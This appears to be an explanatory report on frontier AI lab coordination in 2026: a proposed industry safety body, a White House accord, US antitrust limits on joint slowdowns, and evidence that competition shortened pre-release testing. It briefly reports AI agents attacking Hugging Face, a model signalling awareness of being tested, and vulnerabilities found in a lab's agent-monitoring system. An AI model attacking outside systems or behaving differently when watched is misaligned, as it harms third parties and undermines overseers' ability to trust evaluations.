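The third job could matter more than it seems to, because a lab that promises to hold a model back until its safeguards are adequate usually decides for itself what "adequate" means. With a shared definition, outsiders could see whether two labs were keeping the same promise. Incident rules would help too. In July, rivals didn't learn that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face until OpenAI chose to disclose it.

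The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up and wanted to add to its tests. It was unclear how the two bodies would divide the work. Outsiders could not easily judge what the government's testing lacked, because the administration's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models was not public. On September 9 a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish it, according to ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

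A SAFA limited to certifying auditors would be cheap to run but would depend on what the auditors reported. If it did its own testing, it would have its own evidence but would need scarce experts, a great deal of computing power and very good security. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, a body with early access to every lab's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

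### Who might run it

People discussed for chief executive, chair or other senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were also discussed. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar but had not formally contacted everyone. The mix of Republicans and Democrats suggests that the companies wanted SAFA to survive a change of government.

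Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Both know the subject well but have ties that SAFA would have to manage. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. METR evaluates models for the labs, so it might apply for certification from a body that its founder advised. Neither adviser would necessarily be biased, but their ties show how few people have the necessary expertise without some connection to the labs.

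Hassabis, now Google DeepMind's chairman, has said he will spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). But he no longer manages the daily operations that a SAFA review might delay.

Accounts conflict on whether SAFA has launched, so it is safest to treat it as a plan. No launch announcement from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic was known as of early December 2026. The last well-sourced reports, from September, described an organization without a chief executive, agreed membership rules or stated enforcement powers.

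### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Five days after The Information's report on SAFA, the White House backed a different approach. On September 29, executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Zuckerberg and Huang signed alongside Amodei, Musk, Pichai and Brockman. Nadella and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

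Each company agreed to four layers of protection, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes and summarizes from the text.

| Layer | What the company agrees to do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking into systems in unintended ways |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work, and fix problems |
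| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the process and receive reports from the other layers |

The first layer goes further than Hassabis's plan in one respect. The body he proposes would review models shortly before release, but the accord's controls are supposed to apply during training, so they would also cover internal models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

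The accord's weakness is that each company judges itself by its own standard. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could hire auditors and ask them very different questions. The accord has no penalties, but the signers agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that the commitments might later become law.

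The plan gained some deadlines on December 3, when administration officials met the companies. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance, according to a White House statement carried in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor, but they will find it much harder to tell how much the auditor was allowed to see.

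SAFA and the accord could work together, since SAFA would certify auditors and the accord requires companies to hire them. But companies that meet the December deadline will probably choose their auditors before SAFA has certified any, and may then resist changing them. The accord's regular meetings also give Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia a place to discuss standards outside a body they didn't create.

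### Who could refuse a release

| Arrangement | Power over a member | Who pays | What a member loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA, for comparison | Can fine, suspend or expel a brokerage | Members, through fees | Most business with the public |
| Frontier Model Forum | None | Member companies | Shared warnings and a say in guidance |
| Hassabis's proposal | None at first; later, models that fail can't enter the US market | Mostly the industry | Little at first; later, the US market |
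| Musk's peer review | Rivals can object, with government as a last resort | Not specified | Not specified |
| SAFA | Not yet set out | Not reported | Not reported |
| White House Accord | None | Each company, for its own auditor | Some reputation |

Apart from the lab itself, only the government can now stop a frontier release in the United States. It showed this in June, though it used an export-control order that was not designed for safety testing. According to TechCentral, some critics of Hassabis's plan worry that it would give Washington an easier way to use that power. That would be an improvement if officials followed published tests, but it would be dangerous if they could punish a company they disliked by failing its model. Hassabis wants a board on which independent members outnumber industry members. This would protect against both the companies and the government, but only if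 neither could choose all the independent members.

Even if SAFA couldn't block a release, it could affect one by publishing a bad test result. A bank might not buy a model that had failed SAFA's tests, and a court might ask why the company had sold it anyway. But the reported plans don't settle whether SAFA would have the right to publish.

A review also takes time, and even a 30-day wait would be expensive for a company like Anthropic that depends on its newest models. The wait would cost much less if the review ran alongside the lab's own testing, or if every rival had to wait as well. The labs in SAFA therefore have a selfish reason to want Meta and SpaceXAI to join.

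### Who pays, and what happens if a lab leaves

Hassabis wants most of the money to come from the industry because testing needs highly paid experts and expensive computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing debt paid the agencies that rated it. The article, which Tabassi wrote with two others, proposes splitting the funding. Only neutral funders outside the industry would pay for deciding what counts as safe, while the labs would pay for shared testing equipment. This deals with the most serious conflict of interest, but those outside funders would still have to be found.

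Industry money is less dangerous when companies can't withdraw it. A brokerage that dislikes a FINRA decision has to keep paying its fees or give up most of its business. If SAFA depended on three founders paying equal shares, one departure would remove a third of its budget, and its staff would know this when they reviewed a founder's model. It would help if labs paid for a few years in advance and had to publish their reasons for leaving.

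Outside evaluators now get access to models at each company's discretion, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. A lab could stay in SAFA, pay its share and still show the testers very little. A contract could guarantee access, and SAFA could enforce it in court without a new law. But a lab could refuse to sign or renew the contract, so only the government could make participation compulsory.

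Voluntary membership may still help, because incident reports and regular audits would let labs detect a rival's breach sooner, which makes restraint easier to sustain. These measures would help less if a lab expected its rivals to leave as soon as the rules became burdensome.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier thresholds, so startups and university labs wouldn't have to pay for tests that only giant companies could afford. According to 李, SAFA's planners also expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, though SAFA could assess their models later if those models became capable enough.

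This spares smaller developers the cost of the rules at first, but their competitors could still write those rules. A developer that reached the threshold in 2028 might have to meet standards that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had designed around their own products. Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, raised this objection in September. In November Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a pledge to develop common technical standards. Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Cohere's signature suggests that Gomez does not object to common standards in themselves.

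Hassabis's board would include open-source representatives. SAFA's planners had not settled who could join, so it is too early to say whether SAFA will exclude smaller companies. Publishing draft standards and inviting objections would be an easy way to reduce that risk.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, present a harder problem. A lab can fix or withdraw a flawed model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have copied, so review before release matters more for open models. Yet their developers have the least reason to take part in the proposed review. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had reached frontier-level performance by the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Hassabis wants to test such models too, but he does not explain how a US body would compel a Chinese developer to submit one.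 A US ban on deploying the model might keep it out of large American companies, but people elsewhere could still download it.

李 reports that one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that a new organization would solve the problem, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another body. SAFA's planners could answer this criticism by giving SAFA a power that the Forum lacks, such as a contractual right to test members' models and publish the results.

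## What competition law lets rivals agree

US antitrust law applies to any joint arrangement among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whether a shared test written by SAFA or a slower pace of development, because they are competitors. The law gives rivals considerable freedom to work together on safety, but it is much stricter when they agree to produce less or release products later.

### What counts as an agreement

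Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to show that separate companies made an agreement that unreasonably restrained competition.

A shared understanding counts as an agreement even if nothing is signed, and a court can infer one from what the companies did and said. But companies that merely watch each other and act alike have not agreed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They pointed to the companies' similar behavior and to a chief executive's public remark that competing in a neighbor's territory might earn a quick dollar but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough for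 the case to go forward, because each company could have had its own reasons for staying in its own territory.

Public statements can therefore be evidence of an agreement, but a court will ask whether they make sense without one. Four executives who have seen the same incident may voice the same fear independently. The evidence would be far more incriminating if one of them offered to delay a model on condition that rivals did too, the rivals accepted, and the delays followed. Of the September 12 replies, Altman's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators looked most like the acceptance of an offer. But evaluators don't by themselves reduce what either company sells, so that promise is an unlikely target for an antitrust case.

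The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can step in before anyone agrees, because it enforces a separate ban on unfair methods of competition and has used it against companies that invited a rival to collude. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, which it accused of using a call with stock analysts to propose an end to a price war with its only competitor. In his essay, Amodei also appealed publicly to rivals to hold back, but he asked for the government's permission too, which makes the essay hard to present as an invitation to break the law.

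The penalties explain why company lawyers are nervous. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges, and executives can go to prison. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and a private plaintiff who wins normally collects three times the loss. In a hypothetical case where 10 million subscribers proved they had each lost $12 over a year, their $120 million loss would become a $360 million award.

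### Why safety is a weak defense

Some agreements between companies are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without asking what effect they had or why the companies made them. Price fixing is illegal per se, and so, usually, is an agreement to produce less, called an output restriction. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a court could treat an agreement to delay models or limit their capabilities as an output restriction.

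The court's choice of legal standard would probably decide a case about a slowdown. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety argument could save an agreement that a court saw as a plain restriction on output. Felstead is slightly less doubtful, because courts sometimes avoid the per se rule when an arrangement is unfamiliar or when rivals have to cooperate for the product to exist. The Supreme Court applied the second exception to college football in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) because teams need common rules to play each other, but it still struck down the limits on televised games. A lab can build a model without its rivals' cooperation, so it would have to argue mainly that the arrangement is unfamiliar.

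The leading case on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public, which is close to the labs' account of a race to the bottom. The Supreme Court rejected the defense without deciding whether the danger was real. It reasoned that Congress had made competition the general rule, and that defendants can't avoid the rule by arguing that competition is harmful in their industry.

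This makes sense because nearly any cartel can name a public benefit, and judges are badly placed to decide how much competition an industry should have. The Court's reasoning doesn't depend on the size of the danger, so it applies to the labs even though they fear a far larger disaster than a collapsed bridge. Public safety arguments do badly even under the rule of reason, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Labs would do better to argue that cooperation gives customers a better product, because courts do weigh that benefit.

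### From a warning to a speed limit

| What the labs do together | Likely treatment today | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share a security threat | Usually lawful | The message also reveals prices, customers or launch plans |
| Share test results | Usually lawful | The results concern unreleased models |
| Set a common test | Rule of reason | The test shuts out competitors, or the labs also agree on what to do with the results |
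| Delay releases | Serious risk of per se condemnation | A law requires the delay |
| Cap the rate of progress | The greatest risk | A law sets the cap |

Sharing information about threats has the best legal footing because Congress and the agencies have dealt with a similar problem before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies were reluctant to share information about cyberattacks because their advisers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies announced that the law should not prevent such sharing, and Congress exempted it from antitrust law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That exemption easily covers a warning about hackers in a lab's servers, but it may not cover a warning about a prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen, because Congress was thinking of attacks on computer systems.

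When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they learned little of commercial value, since the models were already on sale. Testing unreleased models would carry more legal risk, because each lab would learn about its rival's next product.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 partially protects joint research and standard setting. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, a plaintiff can recover only its actual loss instead of three times that amount, and partners who win in court may recover their legal fees. Two labs that signed a contract to design a test for deceptive behavior would probably qualify.

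The act has gaps that matter for AI. Felstead points out that it excludes agreements restricting the marketing or distribution of a product, so it probably wouldn't cover a joint delay. It protects research partners only when they make or carry out a contract, which leaves out informal contact between researchers. It protects an organization that writes standards, if its procedures are open and balanced, but not the companies that take part. SAFA might therefore be protected while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were not.

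Courts have reason to watch standard setting closely. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned makers of steel electrical conduit who said that plastic conduit was dangerous and packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their supporters to keep it out of the association's model code. A jury found them liable, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. If the leading AI labs designed a test around their own products, they could face a similar lawsuit.

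The legal risk of a joint delay depends on how the labs arrange it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that labs stop work on a type of model when one model of that type fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead assesses four versions of their plan.

- Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure. This carries little risk because there is no agreement.
- The labs sign a contract to pause together. A court might condemn it per se.
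- Each lab hires the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports that another lab's model has failed. One lab's failure would still stop another's work, but an independent auditor with fixed criteria would strengthen the case for the rule of reason.
- A law requires the pause. Labs that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

Without a new law, the legally safest way to pause also gives each lab the least assurance that its rivals will pause too.

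OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it has a similar problem. A company may decide on its own to stop competing, but Felstead argues that assisting the other lab would presumably require that lab's consent, which might turn the pledge into an agreement to produce less.

A general cap on progress would be harder to defend than a single delay, because it would cover every model and might have no end date. Holland & Knight suggests that a court would treat labs very differently if they funded safety research together but set their own timelines.

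European law has a similar ban but states its exceptions more explicitly. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. It exempts those that promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit and restrict competition no more than necessary. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts some joint research, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is 25 percent or less. The exemption generally doesn't cover agreements to limit output, so the largest labs probably couldn't rely on it for a slowdown.

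### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, six days after the leaders' posts, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to a slowdown that would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

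The plaintiffs' main evidence is the September 12 posts. They also cite the July statement by lab employees about competitive pressure as a sign that coordination began earlier. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't object to a lab slowing down alone, or to labs asking the government for regulation or an exemption. They say the law doesn't let rivals "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous," in the words of the complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This is essentially the rule from the engineers' case.

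The plaintiffs' legal theory is stronger than their public evidence. The posts set no pace, so it is unclear what the companies agreed to do. The July statement was a request for help from the US government, and since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected competitors who petition the government together. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, and Anthropic released a new version of Opus four days after they sued, although its development began well before the essay.

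The private talks among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could be more damaging, because outsiders don't know what the companies said. If a judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages about those talks, which might be better evidence about coordination than anything the labs have published. No ruling was known as of early December.

### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay, where he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." OpenAI's Chris Lehane replied, in effect, that the companies needed no waiver to talk about safety.

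These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of discussion. Lehane was talking about safety discussions like those that led to SAFA, and most of what they reportedly covered belongs in the first three rows of the table. By Miller's account, Amodei wanted competing labs to be able to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, which belong in the last two rows. OpenAI's question to Congress about an industry-wide slowdown suggests that the company also saw some legal risk in such limits.

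Some antitrust experts also thought Amodei's request was unnecessary, saying that existing law already allows coordination to prevent a catastrophe, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Several pointed to the agencies' earlier statement on cybersecurity, but that statement was about sharing information, so it offers little support for a joint limit on output.

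As Amodei words it, the waiver would cover conversations but not an agreement that came out of them. A promise not to sue from the Justice Department or the FTC wouldn't fully protect the labs either, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue, and only Congress could stop those suits.

### Where the federal agencies stand

The agencies have given the labs little reassurance. In 2000 they published guidelines on how they would judge joint work between competitors, including "safety zones" for collaborations least likely to do harm. One zone covered partners that together held no more than 20 percent of a market. Another covered joint research if at least three independent efforts could substitute for it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Felstead doubts that those limits would have helped the leading labs, but the Just Security article argues that the guidelines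 offered some general comfort.

The agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement. CEI and the Mercatus Center, two free-market research groups, urged them to include guidance on AI safety cooperation.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. Three days after Amodei's essay, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that the regulations would protect established companies from challengers. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His vote is consistent with these remarks because guidelines explain the law, while an exemption changes it.

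The wider administration was also critical, calling the companies' bid "moat-digging", business slang for keeping competitors out. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Amodei, however, had called his own request narrow.

An FTC investigation that became public on September 30 is separate from this dispute. The FTC protects consumers as well as competition, and this investigation concerns the dangers that AI may pose to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The investigation covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. It had reportedly been under way for months, so it did not begin in response to the September posts. The agency had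 not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

The FTC's investigation also covers the evaluator METR, and the agency expected to demand information within weeks, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). Fewer evaluators may want to work closely with labs if they expect legal bills for doing so.

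### The Banks–Schiff proposal

On July 23, 2026, U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to protect some cooperation on AI risks. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about listed dangers and agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce those dangers. The list includes help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control, theft by China and other named countries, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes such outcomes substantially more likely.

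The protection would come with conditions.

- Before a joint delay, the companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing, naming the specific risk and the scope of the delay.
- If someone sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial.
- The attorney general could ask a court to stop even a well-meant delay if it was likely to increase the listed risks overall, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

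The purpose test could be hard to pass, because a lab that is short of chips or behind schedule benefits commercially when its rivals wait, and a plaintiff would point this out. A delay over one model's hacking ability would pass more easily than a general cap on progress. The labs would have to notify the department but would not have to wait for its approval. The notices would be exempt from public records requests, so outsiders might never learn of a joint delay.

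The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage. A summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), focuses on distillation. It cites Anthropic's discovery of roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It lists Google among the bill's supporters. A reader of the summary could easily miss that the bill would also let labs slow down together.

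Supporters had already tried to attach the idea to the annual defense bill. Representative Bob Latta offered a version in June (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*), and Senators Schiff and Banks submitted theirs on July 13. The senators' amendment protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay. The later bill also protects the agreement to delay, which removes a doubt about how much the labs could do after exchanging information.

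The Congressional Record (2026) shows the July amendment as "ordered to lie on the table," meaning senators could take it up later. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation. No exemption was known to have become law by early December.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts about AI. The panel includes former senior enforcers from seven administrations. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber chose the panel, so the result isn't a survey of the whole profession. Guidance would help labs that mainly fear government enforcement, but it wouldn't have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

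### Whether the law has stopped cooperation

Fear of antitrust law has probably stopped some cooperation on security. The best evidence is testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Just Security article, he said that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. Distillation helps competitors copy the labs' products cheaply, so every member would gain from stopping it. Rivalry among members therefore doesn't explain their silence well.

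Meserole represents companies that could benefit from an exemption, and the article comes from people who had developed an earlier proposal for one and advised the bill's sponsors. The article also reports that lab employees often blame their lawyers' caution for the lack of cooperation. They said so off the record, so outsiders can't check the claim.

The evidence about joint testing is weaker. Felstead suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 tests to public models because they feared regulators. The International Center for Law & Economics later cited that suggestion in comments on antitrust policy, but the citation isn't independent evidence for it. The labs may instead have wanted to keep unreleased products away from a rival.

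Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse." The labs' conduct gives this claim some support, because even without an exemption they have exchanged warnings through the Forum, tested one another's models and spent weeks planning SAFA. Antitrust law also doesn't excuse a lab for failing to slow down alone, admit evaluators or publish its test results, since it prohibits none of these.

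It is hard to tell how much of labs' reluctance to join a slowdown comes from legal fear and how much from commercial interest. The legal risk is real, but a lab that expects to lose customers by slowing down has another reason to refuse, and blaming the law is more comfortable than admitting that. Labs could show they are serious by asking the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department explains how it would probably respond to a specific plan. The Just Security article objects that such reviews often take months. That delay is a serious problem for a security threat that needs a response within days, but a much smaller one for a slowdown that lab leaders have been discussing since the summer.

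## Whether rivalry speeds up releases and shortens testing

Antitrust law doesn't stop a lab from giving its own testers more time, but a competitor's launch might. If so, a lab would bring its own launch forward when a rival launched or news of the rival's date came out. Its testers would then have fewer days, and the model would be released with weaker checks or without its safety documents. Journalists and outside testers have found evidence of each step, but rarely of all of them in the same launch.

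### GPT-4o, the best-documented case

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal reported that September that executives wanted to draw attention away from Google. Safety staff had nine days to run more extensive tests than they had originally planned, and worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results. The Washington Post had reported in July that OpenAI squeezed the tests into a single week and invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the Post's sources said.

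OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but admitted that the launch had been stressful. This reply defends the quality of the tests more than the time allowed for them. Both newspapers relied mainly on unnamed employees, some of whom may have been unhappy with the company, but their accounts agree on the main point.

It is less clear whether the rush changed the outcome. The Journal's sources said a later analysis found that GPT-4o had exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds. OpenAI stood by its original rating of medium risk, and its rules allowed it to release models with that rating.

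The evidence that Google's date changed OpenAI's is weaker. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that Altman moved the launch to an earlier date after learning when Google would present its new Gemini model. The allegation fits the Journal's account, but executives could also have picked a date before Google's conference from the start.

### From months to days

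The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. The newspaper's eight sources knew the company's testing process, and some blamed competitive pressure. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released later that month. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing.

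METR, the institute that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, also wrote that it had tested o3 in a "relatively short time" and with only simple tools. It thought more effort might have drawn better performance from the model. Because METR is a named source, its statement is stronger evidence of a short test than the anonymous accounts, but it does not show why the time was short.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That is plausible for tests with a fixed set of questions, which a computer can run overnight on each new version. Automation helps less with dangers nobody has thought to test for, and the capabilities that took two months to find in GPT-4 may have been of that kind. The newspaper's sources also complained that OpenAI ran some tests on earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI said those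 versions were basically identical to the final ones.

Testing early versions of a model lets a lab start before training is over, so it isn't necessarily a bad sign. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released in February 2025, as well as the final model. The time between finishing a model and launching it can therefore understate how long the lab spent testing. Late tests can still delay a release. Time magazine reported in 2026 that a trial shortly before the Claude 3.7 Sonnet launch suggested the model might help someone make a biological weapon, and that Anthropic briefly held it back to make sure it was safe. Rivals were about to launch models that month, so competition doesn't always lead a lab to ignore a bad result.

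### Documents that arrived late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published its model card, Google's version of a system card, about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.

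A lab can finish its tests on time and be slow to write them up, so a late document doesn't prove that the testing was late. But outsiders couldn't tell which had happened during the weeks when people were already using the model. The evidence of a link to rivalry is also weaker here than for GPT-4o, because no comparable account from inside Google or xAI connects the missing documents to a competitor's launch.

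### "Code red" and same-day launches

Executives have sometimes told their staff that a rival's product requires a faster response. Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Altman sent OpenAI's staff a "code red" memo about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. He told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising.

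OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 29 days after GPT-5.1. The Verge reported that the company had planned the launch for later in the month and moved it up because of competition. According to The Wall Street Journal, some employees had asked for more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the extra resources had helped, but that GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months and the memo was not the reason for its release that week.

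Simo had an interest in denying a rush, but both accounts could be true, because a company can spend months on a model and still bring its launch forward by a week or two. The memo is good evidence that a rival's launch changed OpenAI's priorities, and fairly good evidence that it changed a launch date. The memo isn't evidence of weaker safety tests, because the employees reportedly wanted time to make the model better, not specifically to make it safer.

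Same-day launches are weaker evidence of a race than the memo. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. TechCrunch reported that both had planned to announce at the same hour, and that Anthropic moved its announcement forward by 15 minutes. That change was too small to have cut a safety test.

Some shared dates will also occur by chance. If two labs each made seven major launches a year, on days picked at random from 250 working days, they would share a date about once every five years (7 × 7 ÷ 250 ≈ 0.2 times a year). Shared dates would be more common if both labs tended to launch midweek, or if smaller products were counted. The November 2025 releases, when all four labs released a major model within 13 days, are harder to explain by chance, but the labs may have been aiming for the same end-of-year business customers.

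### What outside testers had time for in 2026

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 also contains one of the most specific accounts of an outside tester running short of time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received an early version on January 24 and another on January 26. The model's outputs often included remarks that it was probably being tested, which made its good behavior hard to interpret. Apollo decided it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment, and these would take a long time. It gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model 12 days after Apollo first had access.

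Apollo found no severe misbehavior in its preliminary tests and didn't say that Anthropic had shortened the testing schedule. Still, Anthropic launched the model without an assessment that Apollo, one of its chosen testers, thought would need more time. Testers need longer to reach a conclusion about a model that recognizes tests, so if they get only as many days as they had for its predecessor, they may test it less thoroughly.

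Testers can also learn a lot quickly if they have enough access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks probing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The exercise was not a pre-launch check, so no release date depended on it.

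### Release dates before and after September 12

If the leaders' call for a slowdown changed their companies' plans, the time between major model releases might have grown after September 12, 2026. The table gives the dates of many of the main releases since mid-2025. It isn't complete, so a dash doesn't mean that a lab released nothing.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI (now SpaceXAI) |
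|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–September 2025 | GPT-5 (Aug. 7) | Claude Opus 4.1 (Aug. 5), Sonnet 4.5 (Sept. 29) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, full release (June 17) | Grok 4 (July 9) |
| October–December 2025 | GPT-5.1 (Nov. 12), GPT-5.2 (Dec. 11) | Opus 4.5 (Nov. 24) | Gemini 3 Pro (Nov. 18) | Grok 4.1 (Nov. 17) |
| January–March 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (Feb. 5), GPT-5.4 (Mar. 5) | Opus 4.6 (Feb. 5) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb. 19) | Grok 4.20, test version (Feb.) |
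| April–September 11, 2026 | GPT-5.5 (Apr. 23), GPT-5.6 (summer) | Mythos Preview, selected companies only (Apr. 7), Opus 4.7 (Apr. 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 9), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Sept. 1) | – | – |
| September 12–early December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (mid-Nov.) | Opus 5.5 (Sept. 22), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Nov. 9) | Gemini 4 (by late Oct.) | – |

Anthropic's most capable line, Mythos, allows the cleanest comparison. Fable is the version for general use, with extra safeguards. The gaps between releases before the September statements were 63 and 84 days. The next gap, from September 1 to November 9, was 69 days, within the earlier range. But it began 11 days before Amodei's essay, so there has been no complete gap since the essay. At the earlier average of about 74 days, the next Mythos model would be due in late January 2027. If Anthropic had decided in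 September to take 100 days between releases instead, nobody could tell yet from the release dates.

The gaps between OpenAI's releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 were 97, 29, 56, 28 and 49 days, an average of 52. They varied that much before any leader had called for pacing, so an extra month before the next model would be within the normal range. A longer gap in the autumn also wouldn't necessarily reflect the September statements, because OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release after the July incident. Google and SpaceXAI have too few dated flagship releases for a useful comparison.

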